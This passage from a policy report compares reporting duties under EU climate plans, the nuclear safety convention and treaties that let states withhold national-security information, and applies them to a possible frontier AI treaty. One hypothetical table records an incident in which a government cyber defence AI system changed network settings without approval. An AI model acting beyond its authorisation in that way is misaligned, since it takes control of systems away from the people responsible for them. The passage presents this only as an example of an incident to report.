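Once a state has chosen its 2030 pledge, the Regulation sets interim milestones for reaching it. The state should have covered at least 43 per cent of the distance from its 2020 target to its pledge by 2025, and at least 65 per cent by 2027. Bulgaria, which pledged 34.96 per cent, should reach 24.2 per cent in 2025 and 28.3 per cent in 2027. A state that falls behind must explain how it will catch up. If the EU as a whole is also behind, the state must take extra measures within a year.

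This gives governments a reason to promise less. If Bulgaria had left its pledge at 29.9 per cent, it would have needed only 22 per cent in 2025. The benchmark discourages low pledges by making them conspicuous.

The EU has a stricter benchmark for energy efficiency. According to European Commission (2024) guidance, states may calculate their pledges however they like, but their planned energy consumption must not exceed the result of a formula by more than 2.5 per cent. In the 2023 assessment, 21 of the 27 states had figures above that limit for final energy consumption (the energy that households, businesses and other users consume). Ireland's figure was 31 per cent above its formula result. The stricter rule dates from September 2023, after the deadline for drafts, which partly explains the high figures.

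### Two rounds of plans

The first drafts had obvious gaps even though the template was binding. According to the European Commission's *United in delivering the Energy Union and Climate Action* (2019), the United Kingdom, then still a member, gave no figure for renewables, and Ireland and Sweden offered scenarios without committing to one. Germany and the UK gave no figure for efficiency. The Commission filled the gaps with its own assumptions, so governments that left a number blank were still counted in the total.

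Of the 25 states that pledged a share of renewables, 11 pledged at least their benchmark and 14 pledged less. The Commission calculated that if those 14 and the three without a confirmed pledge all pledged their benchmark shares, the EU would reach 33 per cent, one percentage point above its target at the time. The final plans, without the UK, added up to between 33.1 and 33.7 per cent. The efficiency pledges still fell about three percentage points short of their target.

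The EU then raised its targets, and governments had to update their plans. These are the totals for the second round:

| Goal for 2030 | Drafts, 2023 | Final plans, 2025 | EU target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in net emissions from 1990 | 51 per cent | 54 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Share of renewable energy | 38.6 to 39.3 per cent | About 41 per cent | 42.5 per cent |
| Cut in final energy consumption, compared with an earlier forecast for 2030 | 5.8 per cent | 8.1 per cent | 11.7 per cent |

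The 54 per cent figure depends on governments fully carrying out the measures in their plans, as Agence Europe's *Assessment of national energy and climate plans* points out. But in 2023 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU policies and spending, found little indication that governments' actions would be enough to reach the 2030 targets.

Many governments also submitted their plans late. Updated drafts were due by 30 June 2023, but the European Commission had only 21 to assess by mid-November and said the delays had "significantly compromised the process". CAN Europe (2023), a network of climate campaigners, wrote that its own assessment was "severely hindered" because only a handful of countries had delivered. Belgium, Ireland and Latvia got their recommendations in February 2024, which left them about four months to respond instead of six. Three of the 27 final plans were still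 missing at the end of April 2025, ten months after the deadline.

These are mostly rich countries with experienced ministries and a legal duty to submit. A treaty that relies on comments between the draft and final plans would probably face worse delays, so it should allow the reviewer to publish an assessment without waiting for the last draft.

### Did the review raise the pledges?

The Council of the EU (2025), which represents the member governments, says that states "substantially improved their plans" after the recommendations, and that this shows the value of cooperating with the Commission. The timing is consistent with this account, and Bulgaria's pledge moved toward the benchmark.

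But the comparison between drafts and final plans probably exaggerates the effect of the review. Finland, France, Malta, the Netherlands and Sweden submitted drafts without updating their renewables pledges, so the Commission's total for the drafts used their old ones. Malta's old pledge was 11.5 per cent for 2030, less than the 12.2 per cent it had already reached in 2021. Four of the five had said they would update their pledges in their final plans, so some of the later increase was already planned before the Commission made its recommendations.

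A government that expects a recommendation to do more may also start with a low pledge to leave room to raise it later. Every state went through the same review, so there are no unreviewed plans for comparison. The review probably helped, but the totals cannot show by how much.

The three goals also differ in how much freedom states have. The final plans come closest to meeting the target for emissions, where EU law sets binding national limits for much of the economy and a carbon market covers most of the rest. They fall furthest short on efficiency, where national pledges are not binding. This comparison is weak evidence because the goals are not equally hard to reach, but it is a reason not to credit the template with the result on emissions.

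### A revision is due

The Commission plans to publish a proposal in the last quarter of 2026 to "simplify, strengthen and modernise" the Regulation (European Commission, 2026), but none had appeared by early December.

Paperwork is one reason. EIA (2026), an environmental group, notes that the Commission acknowledged in its 2024 evaluation that it could streamline the reporting duties. EIA supports removing overlaps but does not want weaker reporting. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's electricity grid operators, concludes from the same evaluation that the framework has been effective but must adapt to changes in geopolitics, technology and the climate.

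The other aim is to make the plans more useful to investors. Carbon Pulse's *EU eyes 'Governance 2.0' to turn national climate plans into investment roadmaps* (2026) reports that officials want to turn a reporting exercise into "credible investment roadmaps". Investors learn little from the 125 billion euro total in Ireland's plan, for example, because the plan gives no source of funding.

The two aims conflict. CAN Europe (2026) wants each policy in a plan to come with a timeline, a cost, a source of finance and a numerical estimate of its effect. That would make plans far easier to check, but a government with 200 policies would have 800 entries to fill in. The Commission could reduce the work elsewhere by no longer asking for background statistics that other EU bodies already collect.

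### What would survive outside the EU

A treaty could copy several parts of this system that do not depend on EU law. It could require a forecast under existing policies next to every target, so that readers can see the gap. It could have governments publish drafts, let a reviewer comment on them, and require governments that reject the comments to explain why. It could also let the reviewer fill in missing numbers with estimates.

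This kind of review needs a reviewer with enough staff to read the plans and permission to judge them. The Commission has both, and it still struggled to review the plans of 27 countries. The Paris Agreement has 194 Parties, which would have to lift the limits on their reviewers and pay for the reviews.

The benchmark would be harder to copy because it divides up a collective target. EU members share a binding target of 42.5 per cent and must make their pledges add up to it. The Paris Parties share only a temperature goal, and a treaty on frontier AI would have nothing comparable to divide.

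If the pledges are too low, the Commission must propose further measures at EU level. A large majority of governments, together with the European Parliament, can usually adopt these measures even if some governments object. The Commission can also take a state that breaks the Regulation to the EU's Court of Justice. A government that ignores a recommendation therefore risks ending up with a law it likes less. Under a global treaty that works by consensus, it could block that law as well.

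## What has article-by-article reporting achieved for nuclear safety?

Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety review one another's national reports rather than relying on a central reviewer like the European Commission. Each report goes through the treaty article by article. The system has led almost every country with nuclear power plants to explain its safety arrangements to other governments, but nobody has been able to measure how much safer the plants are as a result. In one conspicuous failure, Japan reported in 2010 that it had implemented the treaty, and the Fukushima accident followed in March 2011.

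### Binding duties, optional contents

Governments adopted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) conference in June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. Each member must have safety laws and an independent regulator, assess the sites and designs of its plants, and prepare for emergencies. These duties are general. The treaty does not specify how high a sea wall must be, for example, and the IAEA's technical standards are voluntary.

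GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a review by the US Congress's audit office, reports that officials designed the treaty to attract as many countries as possible, especially those with potentially unsafe Soviet-designed reactors. The treaty carries no sanctions. By 2015 every country using nuclear power plants except Iran had joined, and Iran still has not.

The nuclear convention's design is almost the reverse of the Paris Agreement's. Under the Paris Agreement, each Party chooses its own pledge but must provide the listed information. Members of the nuclear convention all have the same general duties and must report on them, but each largely decides what to write.

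The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding National Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025), the eighth revision of INFCIRC/572, lists material that "may be useful to include" in a report. The convention's members agreed on the list. Each state may choose the form, length and structure it thinks necessary, although reports should be as similar as possible to make comparison easier. If an item on the list seems to add a new duty, the treaty's text prevails. The guidelines use the word "mandatory" only once, for a new member's first report, which must list its existing plants and cover their safety assessments and any decisions to upgrade or close them.

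For each article, a state should summarise how it complies, describe its laws, explain how the regulator and plant operators carry them out, and note changes since the last report. It should also separate legal requirements from what has happened in practice. This advice is useful because a government can easily describe its regulations at length without saying whether anyone follows them.

### What a state writes about siting

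Article 17, on where to build plants, has four parts:

| Duty | What the guidelines suggest a state describe |
|---|---|
| Assess features of the site that affect safety | Laws, criteria and assessments, and protection against aircraft crashes, floods, earthquakes and chains of events such as an earthquake that causes a tsunami |
| Assess the plant's likely effect on people and the environment | The criteria, and how the regulator applies them in licensing |
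| Reassess the site as necessary | Recent reassessments and their results |
| Consult countries that the plant could affect | Arrangements with neighbours and other countries |

A state can answer every item without giving a figure that other states could compare with their own. The list does not include, for example, the largest flood each plant could withstand.

France's report for the 2026 meeting covers safety from design through operation. According to the French nuclear regulator's account, *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (ASNR, 2026), other countries discussing the report praised France's work to protect plants from external hazards such as aircraft and to adapt them to climate change. They also praised the periodic reviews in which France tries to bring its older reactors as close as possible to the safety level of new ones.

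Sixty-one of the 98 members have no nuclear plants. The guidelines encourage them to report on their laws, regulator and emergency plans, and say that those an accident abroad could affect should describe how they prepare and test their plans for one. That gives them something to report and a reason to read their neighbours' reports. States without frontier AI developers could have a similar role in an AI treaty.

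### From report to verdict

France's report took almost eight months to go through the latest round:

| Step | Deadline or date | What happened to France's report |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the report | 1 September 2025 | France submitted it on 28 August |
| Send written questions | 15 December 2025 | Other countries sent more than 240 |
| Answer them | 16 March 2026 | The regulator and plant operators prepared answers |
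| Discuss the report in a country group | 13 to 24 April 2026 | France presented it on 17 April |
| Record findings | At the end of the discussion | One good practice, nine areas of good performance and two "key issues" |

The members met in seven country groups, each with a mix of large, small and non-nuclear countries. A group can record four kinds of finding under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), which the members revised again in 2025. A "good practice" is a proven measure that few other countries have adopted, while an "area of good performance" may be common elsewhere. A "suggestion" is an action needed to carry out the treaty better. A "challenge" is either a weakness or a difficult task.

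France's good practice was an industry plan to anticipate shortages of skilled staff. The two key issues, presumably "challenges" in the treaty's terms, were how to review several applications for new reactors at once and whether existing reactors could run for more than 60 years. Both concern the regulator's future work rather than faults in its past work.

Unlike the experts who review Paris reports, nuclear safety reviewers may say that a country's measures need to improve. But the group adopts its findings by consensus, and the country under review is a member, so a government that objects strongly to a suggestion can probably keep it out or soften it. Once the group has recorded a finding, though, the country should explain what it has done about it in its next report, three years later.

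The members also update what the reports cover without amending the treaty. At their 2026 meeting, they identified five common issues, including extreme weather, supply chains and the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear safety work. The meeting's president recommended that countries cover these issues in their reports for the next meeting, in April 2029.

### Who takes part

The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2023) and *Summary Report* (2026) give figures for the last two meetings. The 2023 meeting combined two rounds because of the pandemic, and its figures for reports and questions are for the later round.

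| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 91 | 98 |
| Absent from the meeting | 10 | 11 |
| No report | 8 | 13 |
| Late report | 9 | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Questions never answered | 72 | 79 |
| Good practices | 15 | 22 |
| Areas of good performance | 241 | 207 |
| Challenges | 201 | 164 |
| Suggestions | 61 | 57 |

None of the 13 countries without a report in 2026 has a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports matter less than it may seem. Some of the smaller lapses are more worrying. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, reported late. Mexico, which operates two reactors, asked no questions. Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, was one of three members that failed to respond to the written questions they received.

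Members have complained about partial participation at every review meeting since 2017. The 2026 meeting chose mild remedies. It encouraged countries to take part in the whole process and asked the IAEA for more training. Nobody proposed a penalty, and a penalty might do more harm than good if it drove out poor countries that have no nuclear plants.

### What changed after Fukushima

Japan's 2010 report said the country "has ensured implementation" of the convention. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, concludes that Japan had apparently not met its standards, especially on the regulator's independence and the siting of plants. The convention has an article on each of these subjects, so it covered the right topics. Its duties are also binding, and Cavoski (2013) considers whether Japan was internationally responsible for breaching them. But peer reviewers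 rely on a government's own account and do not inspect its plants, and these weaknesses remained after four review meetings before the Fukushima accident.

Soon after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed that the IAEA's safety standards and its expert missions to individual countries become compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In August 2012 the members instead revised the guidelines to make reviews stronger and more open, and set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, according to AFP's *Post-Fukushima meeting calls for more work on nuclear safety* (2012).

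Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with an amendment to Article 18, on design and construction. Its most contentious sentence applied the safety objectives for new plants to existing ones. European countries mostly supported it, since they had long made owners upgrade their plants. The United States had relied more on cheaper measures, and countries with older reactors feared having to close them. Companies that sell reactors also lobbied their governments, worried that the rule would favour a competitor's design.

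If members could not reach consensus, adopting an amendment required a two-thirds majority of all of them, and three quarters would then have to ratify it. The Swiss regulator's head, Hans Wanner, said that too many countries could not have done so for domestic reasons, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. The members decided to work by consensus, and in February 2015 they adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains both texts:

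| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratify it | Principles to guide members "as appropriate" |
| New plants | Prevent accidents, and avoid releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time | Much the same, and also avoid early or very large releases |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives, to find and make appropriate improvements | Assess safety regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time |
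| National reports | No new requirement | Cover the principles, and describe measures and plans for improving existing plants |

The members moved a disputed safety rule from the treaty to the reports. A government with old reactors did not have to promise to make them match new ones, but was expected to explain what it was doing to improve them.

Wanner called the result a success for nuclear safety worldwide in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, published by his own agency, ENSI. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". France's regulator also regretted that the declaration did not strengthen anyone's legal obligations.

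Both verdicts are defensible. The declaration applied from the next round of reports, whereas a 2005 amendment to a treaty on protecting nuclear material was still not in force ten years later. By 2023, every member that operates plants had covered the principles in its report except one, which did so in its presentation. This is good evidence that a non-binding text can change what governments report, but weaker evidence that it changes the plants themselves, because "reasonably practicable" leaves each country to decide which improvements are worth the cost.

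### Candour and secrecy

Some governments treat the review partly as a showcase. The 2023 meeting's officers considered limiting how many good practices countries and their reviewers could propose, because there were so many. In 2026 Lithuania put forward its own emergency preparedness as a good practice. Its regulator, VATESI, later announced in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all participants agreed the country was properly fulfilling its obligations. In the 2026 findings, praise outnumbered suggestions by four to one, though some of the 164 challenges were also criticisms.

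Written answers also vary in quality. The 2023 summary report notes that members answered some questions "without technical substance". Country groups differed in how readily they praised or criticized, and checklists introduced in 2024 did not solve this.

Outsiders can't easily judge how tough the questioning is, because the treaty's confidentiality rules keep the group sessions closed and the published summary does not link findings to particular countries. Closed sessions may make officials more frank, and members cited confidentiality when they decided in 2023 not to allow video links. The countries' reports have become easier to find. GAO had found that fewer countries were posting theirs on the IAEA's website than in 2005, but in 2020 the IAEA posted all the reports it had received for that round. It now posts them after every meeting unless a country objects. The NRC, the US nuclear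 regulator, has also published its answers to other countries' questions, so some governments evidently think they can be open without much risk.

War has exposed another weakness of peer review, which can work only if members agree on which government is responsible for what. Ukraine cannot regulate its Zaporizhzhia plant while Russia controls it, and Russia tried to report on the plant as its own. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argues that only Ukraine is entitled to report on it. The dispute took up much of the time members spent drafting the 2026 summary report, which they had to adopt by consensus.

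### Have the questions changed anything?

Most of the evidence is participants' opinions. GAO surveyed 64 members in 2009 and 2010, and 32 replied. Most thought the convention had strengthened safety, and they rated the duties to have an independent regulator and to write a national report among its most useful parts. Half said the lack of performance metrics limited its usefulness. The guidelines now call for some numbers, such as reported safety incidents over the past three years, but there are no common tables like those in the Paris system.

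Officials who defend the process often stress the work they do before anyone else reads the report. Slovakia's contact for the convention, Mikuláš Turner, says in the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety* that a thorough self-assessment, combined with the peer review, identifies areas for improvement. Officials said much the same about the first Paris transparency reports. The claim is plausible, but Japan also assessed itself under the convention before the Fukushima accident.

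The convention has had at least one traceable effect on law. A 2009 EU directive on nuclear safety drew partly on its obligations, and EU members had to write the directive into national law by 2011. But that effect came from the convention's obligations, not from countries' questions about each other's reports. Nobody seems to have publicly traced a new regulation or plant upgrade to such a question.

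The convention's effects are also hard to separate from those of other safety efforts. The United States and 20 other donors contributed $1.9 billion to improve safety in countries with Soviet-designed reactors. That money probably did more for those plants than written questions under the convention could. After Fukushima, national regulators began stress tests of their plants without waiting for the next review meeting. Hibbs thinks the convention may well have raised countries' aspirations but says its success "can't really be quantified".

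In 2026 the members ordered a survey of how effective their process is, focusing on recent procedural changes. The survey will presumably collect more opinions. The members could learn more by counting in 2029 how many of the 57 suggestions countries have carried out, and publishing the total. This would take little extra work because the country groups already have to follow up each suggestion, and the total need not identify any country.

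## What may a state withhold for national security?

Content rules depend on disclosure, and governments keep much of their frontier AI policy secret. An army may use a model to plan operations, and an intelligence agency may use one to sort intercepted messages. Officials may also know of unfixed flaws in a model or hold a developer's confidential designs. Few states would join a treaty that required them to publish all this. But if governments could leave out anything sensitive, their reports might omit the uses that worry other countries most.

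Existing treaties and laws either leave security matters out altogether or cover them and limit who may read the details.

### Leaving security out

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has opened for signature an AI convention with three broad exclusions. Under Article 3(2), a member need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these must still comply with international law. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely, which the European Commission (2025) links to the Council of Europe's founding statute. Article 3(3) excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For frontier AI, the research exclusion could matter as much as the other two, because a developer's most capable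 model is often unreleased.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" that applies to any type of entity, so it can cover a company working for an intelligence agency. Because Article 3(2) does not require members to say when they are relying on the exemption, they can omit security uses from their reports under the convention without comment.

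The EU AI Act has a somewhat narrower exclusion. It covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to the army, the Act still applies to the hospital version. According to the post, national security is also hard to separate from public security in practice. A police system that searches for both terrorists and burglars, for example, could count as either.

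The Convention on Nuclear Safety, an IAEA treaty, avoids most such disputes by defining what it covers. It applies to "any land-based civil nuclear power plant", which excludes submarine reactors and reactors that make material for weapons. Officials can easily tell a power station from a submarine, but the same AI model can do both civil and military work, such as summarising medical records and satellite images. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore have to distinguish between uses, which are much harder for outsiders to see.

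### Limiting who can read it

The alternative is to keep security matters within the treaty and restrict access to them. The loosest version is in GATT, the postwar trade agreement. Its *Article XXI Security Exceptions* lets a member withhold information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The words "it considers" leave that judgement to the member itself.

Article 27 of the nuclear convention is nearly as loose. It preserves members' rights "under their law to protect information from disclosure", including information on national security and the physical protection of plants. It does not require them to mark what they leave out. If a government shares protected information, other members must keep it confidential and use it only for the purpose for which they received it.

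The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW carries out, is much stricter. Its secrecy rules, in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, apply to military as well as civil sites. Each state decides which of its information is confidential, but its declarations still go to every other member, who need them to judge whether it is complying. The public gets only general information unless the state agrees to release more.

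The organisation's confidentiality policy, OPCW (2017), sets three levels of secrecy. A document's level determines how carefully recipients must handle it, but does not stop them from receiving information the treaty entitles them to. Under the policy, a claim of confidentiality "shall not be used by a State Party to conceal non-compliance". Highly sensitive papers, such as site plans, may stay at the facility, where inspectors read them during a visit.

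Even this system depends on honest declarations. The OPCW (2026) has concluded that Syria's former government hid the size of its chemical weapons programme. In November 2025 and January 2026, OPCW teams and Syrian officials visited eight undeclared locations that may have been part of the programme. An earlier sample from one of them had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. Confidential handling removes a common excuse for leaving information out, but a government that is breaking the rules still has a reason to hide it. The OPCW could at least send teams to look, which would not be possible under a treaty based only on reports.

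The Paris rules require every Party to report its emissions in all categories, but let it withhold some detail. The Katowice guidelines accept that governments may have to combine some figures "to protect confidential business and military information". UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling* explains that if a figure would reveal a secret, a government can enter the code "C" or combine the figure with others. It must still tell the expert reviewers how it calculated its estimates. Reviewers may ask to see the hidden data, but the government can refuse. If it shares them, it should explain why they need protection, and the reviewers must keep them secret even after the review ends.

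The European Union's AI Act excludes national security from its scope but covers companies' trade secrets. Article 78 requires authorities to protect any trade secrets they receive, including source code.

### What happened to military emissions

States have disclosed very little about their armed forces under the climate rules on confidentiality. Kinney, Weir and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Accounting for the Uncounted* that militaries and their supply chains produce about 5.5 per cent of global emissions. They found that only six countries gave separate figures in their 2025 inventories for fuel burned at fixed military sites and in military vehicles, ships and aircraft. Alexander examined the three largest military spenders in more detail in *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse*.

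| Country | Military fuel in the inventory data available in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Hungary, Norway, Slovakia | Separate figures for fixed sites and for vehicles, ships and aircraft |
| France, United Kingdom | Some data, but not properly separated |
| Japan, Poland, Türkiye | No information |
| Russia | 42 million tonnes for fixed sites, combined with other government agencies. For vehicles, ships and aircraft: "not occurring", "included elsewhere" and "not available" |
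| China | "Not occurring" |
| United States | No inventory submitted |

Russia's figures show how little readers can learn from a combined number. The total in that row fell from 40 million tonnes in 2020 to 15 million in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, then rose to 42 million in 2023. Alexander doubts that the army used less fuel in 2022. Emissions from civilian sources in the same row may have fallen, or officials may have moved some emissions to another row or reported selectively.

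China's entry is worse than a refusal to answer, because the country plainly has an army that burns fuel. Officials should have entered "included elsewhere" if they counted that fuel under transport, or "C", for confidential, if they were keeping it secret. The codes Alexander lists for Russia and China don't include "C", so both governments had an honest way to withhold the figures but used less informative codes.

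Campaigners generally describe the reporting of military emissions as voluntary. Military Emissions Gap's *View your government's military emissions data*, for example, says this is why data are often missing. The Katowice text appears stricter, since it requires estimates for all categories and lets governments combine categories but not leave any out. Fuel that an army burns at home should therefore be in the national total, even if readers can't identify it there. But nobody outside the government can check that it is. Kinney and colleagues also note that military emissions in international waters or airspace need not be reported at all.

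Eco-Business' *Carbon bootprint* reports that some armed forces defend secrecy by arguing that fuel data could give adversaries insight into military operations. This is convincing for a monthly figure from a single air base, but much less so for a yearly national total published two years later. Germany and Norway, both NATO members, publish separate military figures. Governments also disclose military budgets and purchases, and anyone can track many naval vessels and military aircraft in real time.

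Some of the gaps have causes other than the confidentiality clause. The United States sent no inventory for any sector, and China had lighter reporting duties than industrialised countries. The history of special treatment for armed forces probably matters more. According to the Military Emissions Gap project, governments excluded military emissions from Kyoto reporting after pressure from the United States. Kinney and colleagues argue that armed forces are now decades behind in their ability to report. Reporting duties can lead ministries to gather data and develop expertise, and this exemption seems to have discouraged them from doing so.

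CEOBS's *Militaries and conflict* (2026), by a research group that studies the environmental effects of war, found that no government has explicitly committed in its national climate pledge (NDC) to cutting military emissions. The NDCs of the largest military spenders contain no relevant mention of their armed forces.

### Ways to withhold less

A government can often protect a secret without leaving an entry blank, for instance by having its figures combined with those of other countries. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, uses this method. Under UNEP's *Decision I/11*, each government reports its production, imports and exports of every controlled substance. The secretariat combines several countries' data so that no confidential figure is visible, and publishes a world total for each substance. Another government can see the confidential data if it promises in writing to keep them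 secret.

Publishing a combined total hides each country's figure only if enough countries contribute. If just two states report how many advanced chips their armed forces use for AI, and the treaty publishes a total of 50,000, the state that reported 30,000 knows the other reported 20,000. Only a few countries host frontier developers, so a treaty might have to combine figures across agencies or types of use rather than across countries.

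A state can disclose more detail if it pairs a public summary with a restricted annex, as chemical weapons declarations do. Deciding who may read the annex is difficult. The United States and China would hardly want each other to read about their intelligence agencies' AI systems, so the annex might have to go only to a small review team. The climate procedures allow an even more cautious arrangement, in which officials keep the confidential papers in their own possession and let visiting reviewers read them under supervision.

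Sometimes a government can disclose only that a document exists. The climate secretariat keeps a register of the confidential information it receives, listing the year, country, subject and category. If an AI treaty required such a register to be published, readers could learn that a country has a classified rule on military use that has not changed for six years, without seeing the rule.

Secrecy can also have an end date. Under the OPCW's policy, a state may say how long its information should remain classified, but if it doesn't, the information stays classified indefinitely. Even after 20 years, the climate secretariat would ask for a country's consent before releasing confidential review material. A treaty could instead make information public on a fixed date unless the government gives a reason to extend the period. This would work particularly well for information about software flaws,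 since most of the danger passes once users have installed the fix.

Whichever technique a government uses, it should mark each omission and give a reason. For chemical declarations, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 718* lists which fields contain confidential business information. On some forms every field does, on one only a single question does, and on others none do. Marking omissions field by field makes it harder to justify classifying a whole document because of one sensitive line. The mark should also show what kind of information is missing, because an omission can change a reader's conclusion, as METR found when it read the examples Anthropic had left out of its public risk report.

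### One entry in three versions

Imagine a government that uses frontier models in 31 systems. Twenty-four are civilian, and it describes them openly. The other seven belong to the army, the intelligence service and the cyber defence agency. It could write its entry on these seven in three versions:

| Subject | Full version, kept at home | Restricted version, for the review team | Public version |
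|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Three plan army supplies, two translate messages intercepted from a named country, and two search government networks for flaws | Three in logistics, two in intelligence analysis, two in cyber defence | Seven systems in defence and intelligence |
| Models | Names, versions, suppliers and locations | Two models. The national AI institute tested both before use. | The national AI institute tested every model before use |
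| Human control | The text of the rule and the officers responsible | An officer approves every supply order and network change. Nobody checks individual translations. | A classified rule exists, dated 3 March 2026 |
| Serious incidents | In May, a cyber defence system changed network settings without approval. Technical logs attached. | One, in cyber defence. The agency has restricted the system's access. | Four across all 31 government systems |
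| Security flaws | Details of 12 flaws, two of them unrepaired | Twelve found, ten repaired | Details to follow 90 days after repair |
| Omissions | None | Country, suppliers, locations and technical details, because they would reveal intelligence methods or help attackers | Purposes, model names and the text of the rule, under the secrets act. Next review in 2029. |

The public version gives an adversary very little information. The incident total covers all 31 systems, so it does not reveal whether any incident involved the security services. But a member of parliament can ask what rule applies to the seven systems and, if there are 19 in the next report, why the number has risen.

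The review team can also see that nobody checks individual translations, and can ask what would happen if the model misread a threat. It still cannot tell whether the true number of systems is seven or twelve. A parliamentary intelligence committee with access to the full version could compare it with the redacted one and certify that they match. That would help mainly in countries where the committee is independent.

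### How wide should the exception be?

The main argument for a broad exception is that states will not join without one. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exclusions in the Council of Europe's treaty as the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". EU governments would also have a legal objection to a narrow exception, because the Union's founding treaty leaves national security as each member's sole responsibility. A government that has to report on a secret programme may also lie, which misleads readers more than an acknowledged omission.

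A broad exception does not guarantee that states will join, though. The United States got military emissions excluded from Kyoto reporting and then never ratified the protocol. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it covers military sites and lets inspectors into them. But its members had agreed to give up chemical weapons, so they had less to lose by opening their sites, whereas governments intend to keep using AI in their armed forces.

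The argument for a narrow exception is that a broad one would hide some of the most dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and tempt governments to label more of their work as security. ECNL (2023), a group that works on the law affecting civil society, opposed a blanket exception in the AI convention. It pointed out that human rights treaties allow restrictions on security grounds only if the law clearly establishes them and they are necessary and proportionate. A treaty could apply the same test to each omission from a report, although governments would resist letting outsiders decide what is necessary for their security.

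The best compromise is probably to let governments withhold most of a secret document's contents but require them, in nearly all cases, to disclose that it exists. Each government would have to report how many of its security systems use frontier models, whether a rule on human approval applies to them and who checks that agencies follow it. Some intelligence agencies would object, since they often refuse to confirm that a programme exists. But a single count for the whole government would not reveal any particular programme, and a state that refused to publish even that number would probably not have reported honestly under a stricter rule.

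## What do existing AI agreements ask governments to report?

Existing AI agreements ask governments for very little reporting. The first binding treaty on AI requires governments to report, but it is not yet in force and does not list what a report must contain. The most detailed questionnaire is for companies, which answer it voluntarily.

| Instrument | Who reports | What the report must contain | Position in late 2026 |
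|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that join, and the EU | "Details" of how they apply it | 21 signatures by September, not in force |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies, voluntarily | Answers to a common questionnaire | Second version in use since May |
| Paris Call | Governments, researchers and companies that evaluate models | Non-sensitive findings, in a format still to be agreed | Nine governments on the longest list |
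| Manchester Compact | Not settled | Risks and incidents, without further detail so far | British proposal for 2027 |
| UN panel and dialogue on AI | Nobody | Nothing | Set up in 2025 |

### The Council of Europe's reporting duty

The Council of Europe's convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not frontier AI in particular. Like the nuclear safety convention, it gives all Parties the same general duties, such as having measures on transparency and accountability. Article 24 requires each Party to report within two years of joining and periodically after that, "with details of the activities undertaken" to apply two provisions.

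The first provision covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and each Party must apply the whole convention to these. The second covers all other private actors, including most frontier developers. For these actors, a Party only has to "address" the risks, and it chooses how. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures".

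This declaration is a small self-set pledge with a minimum-content rule. A government may choose either route but must tell the other Parties which one. The rule is weak because the convention does not specify how fully a government must describe its "other appropriate measures", and a Party may amend its declaration at any time, even to promise less.

In a report for PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, a committee regretted that the draft convention did not cover public and private actors equally. It hoped that the reporting duty and peer pressure would bring improvements over time. Whether that happens depends on what the reports contain. Suppose a country with two frontier developers chooses "other appropriate measures". Its first report could describe an ethics code for ministries and some voluntary guidelines for companies without mentioning either developer. Article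 24 gives other governments little basis for calling that report incomplete. The exclusions for national security and for research on unreleased systems would let the country leave out even more.

### Who could write the missing list

Article 24 also provides that the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of the convention's members, "shall determine the format and the process" for reports. A similar clause in the Paris Agreement let its members write the Katowice list, but that clause concerns information rather than format.

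A power to set the format of reports may, in practice, give the Conference some control over their content. If the Conference adopted a form with a box for each frontier developer and the tests that developer must pass, governments would have to fill in the box or visibly leave it empty. But a reluctant government could argue that the power covers only format, and that it owes only "details" of its choosing. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) doesn't settle the point, since it repeats the article almost word for word. It does explain that the Conference's recommendations on interpreting the convention are not legally binding, although Parties should take them into account in good faith.

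The members could also add a list by amending the convention, but an amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it. The power over format is therefore more promising, and the Conference should probably use it in its first year, before governments get used to reporting as they please.

That year has not begun. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a member state. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), published in September, mentions no other ratification.

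Even a sudden rush of ratifications would not produce reports soon. If four more signatories, including three member states, had ratified by 15 December 2026, this would be the timetable:

| Step | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
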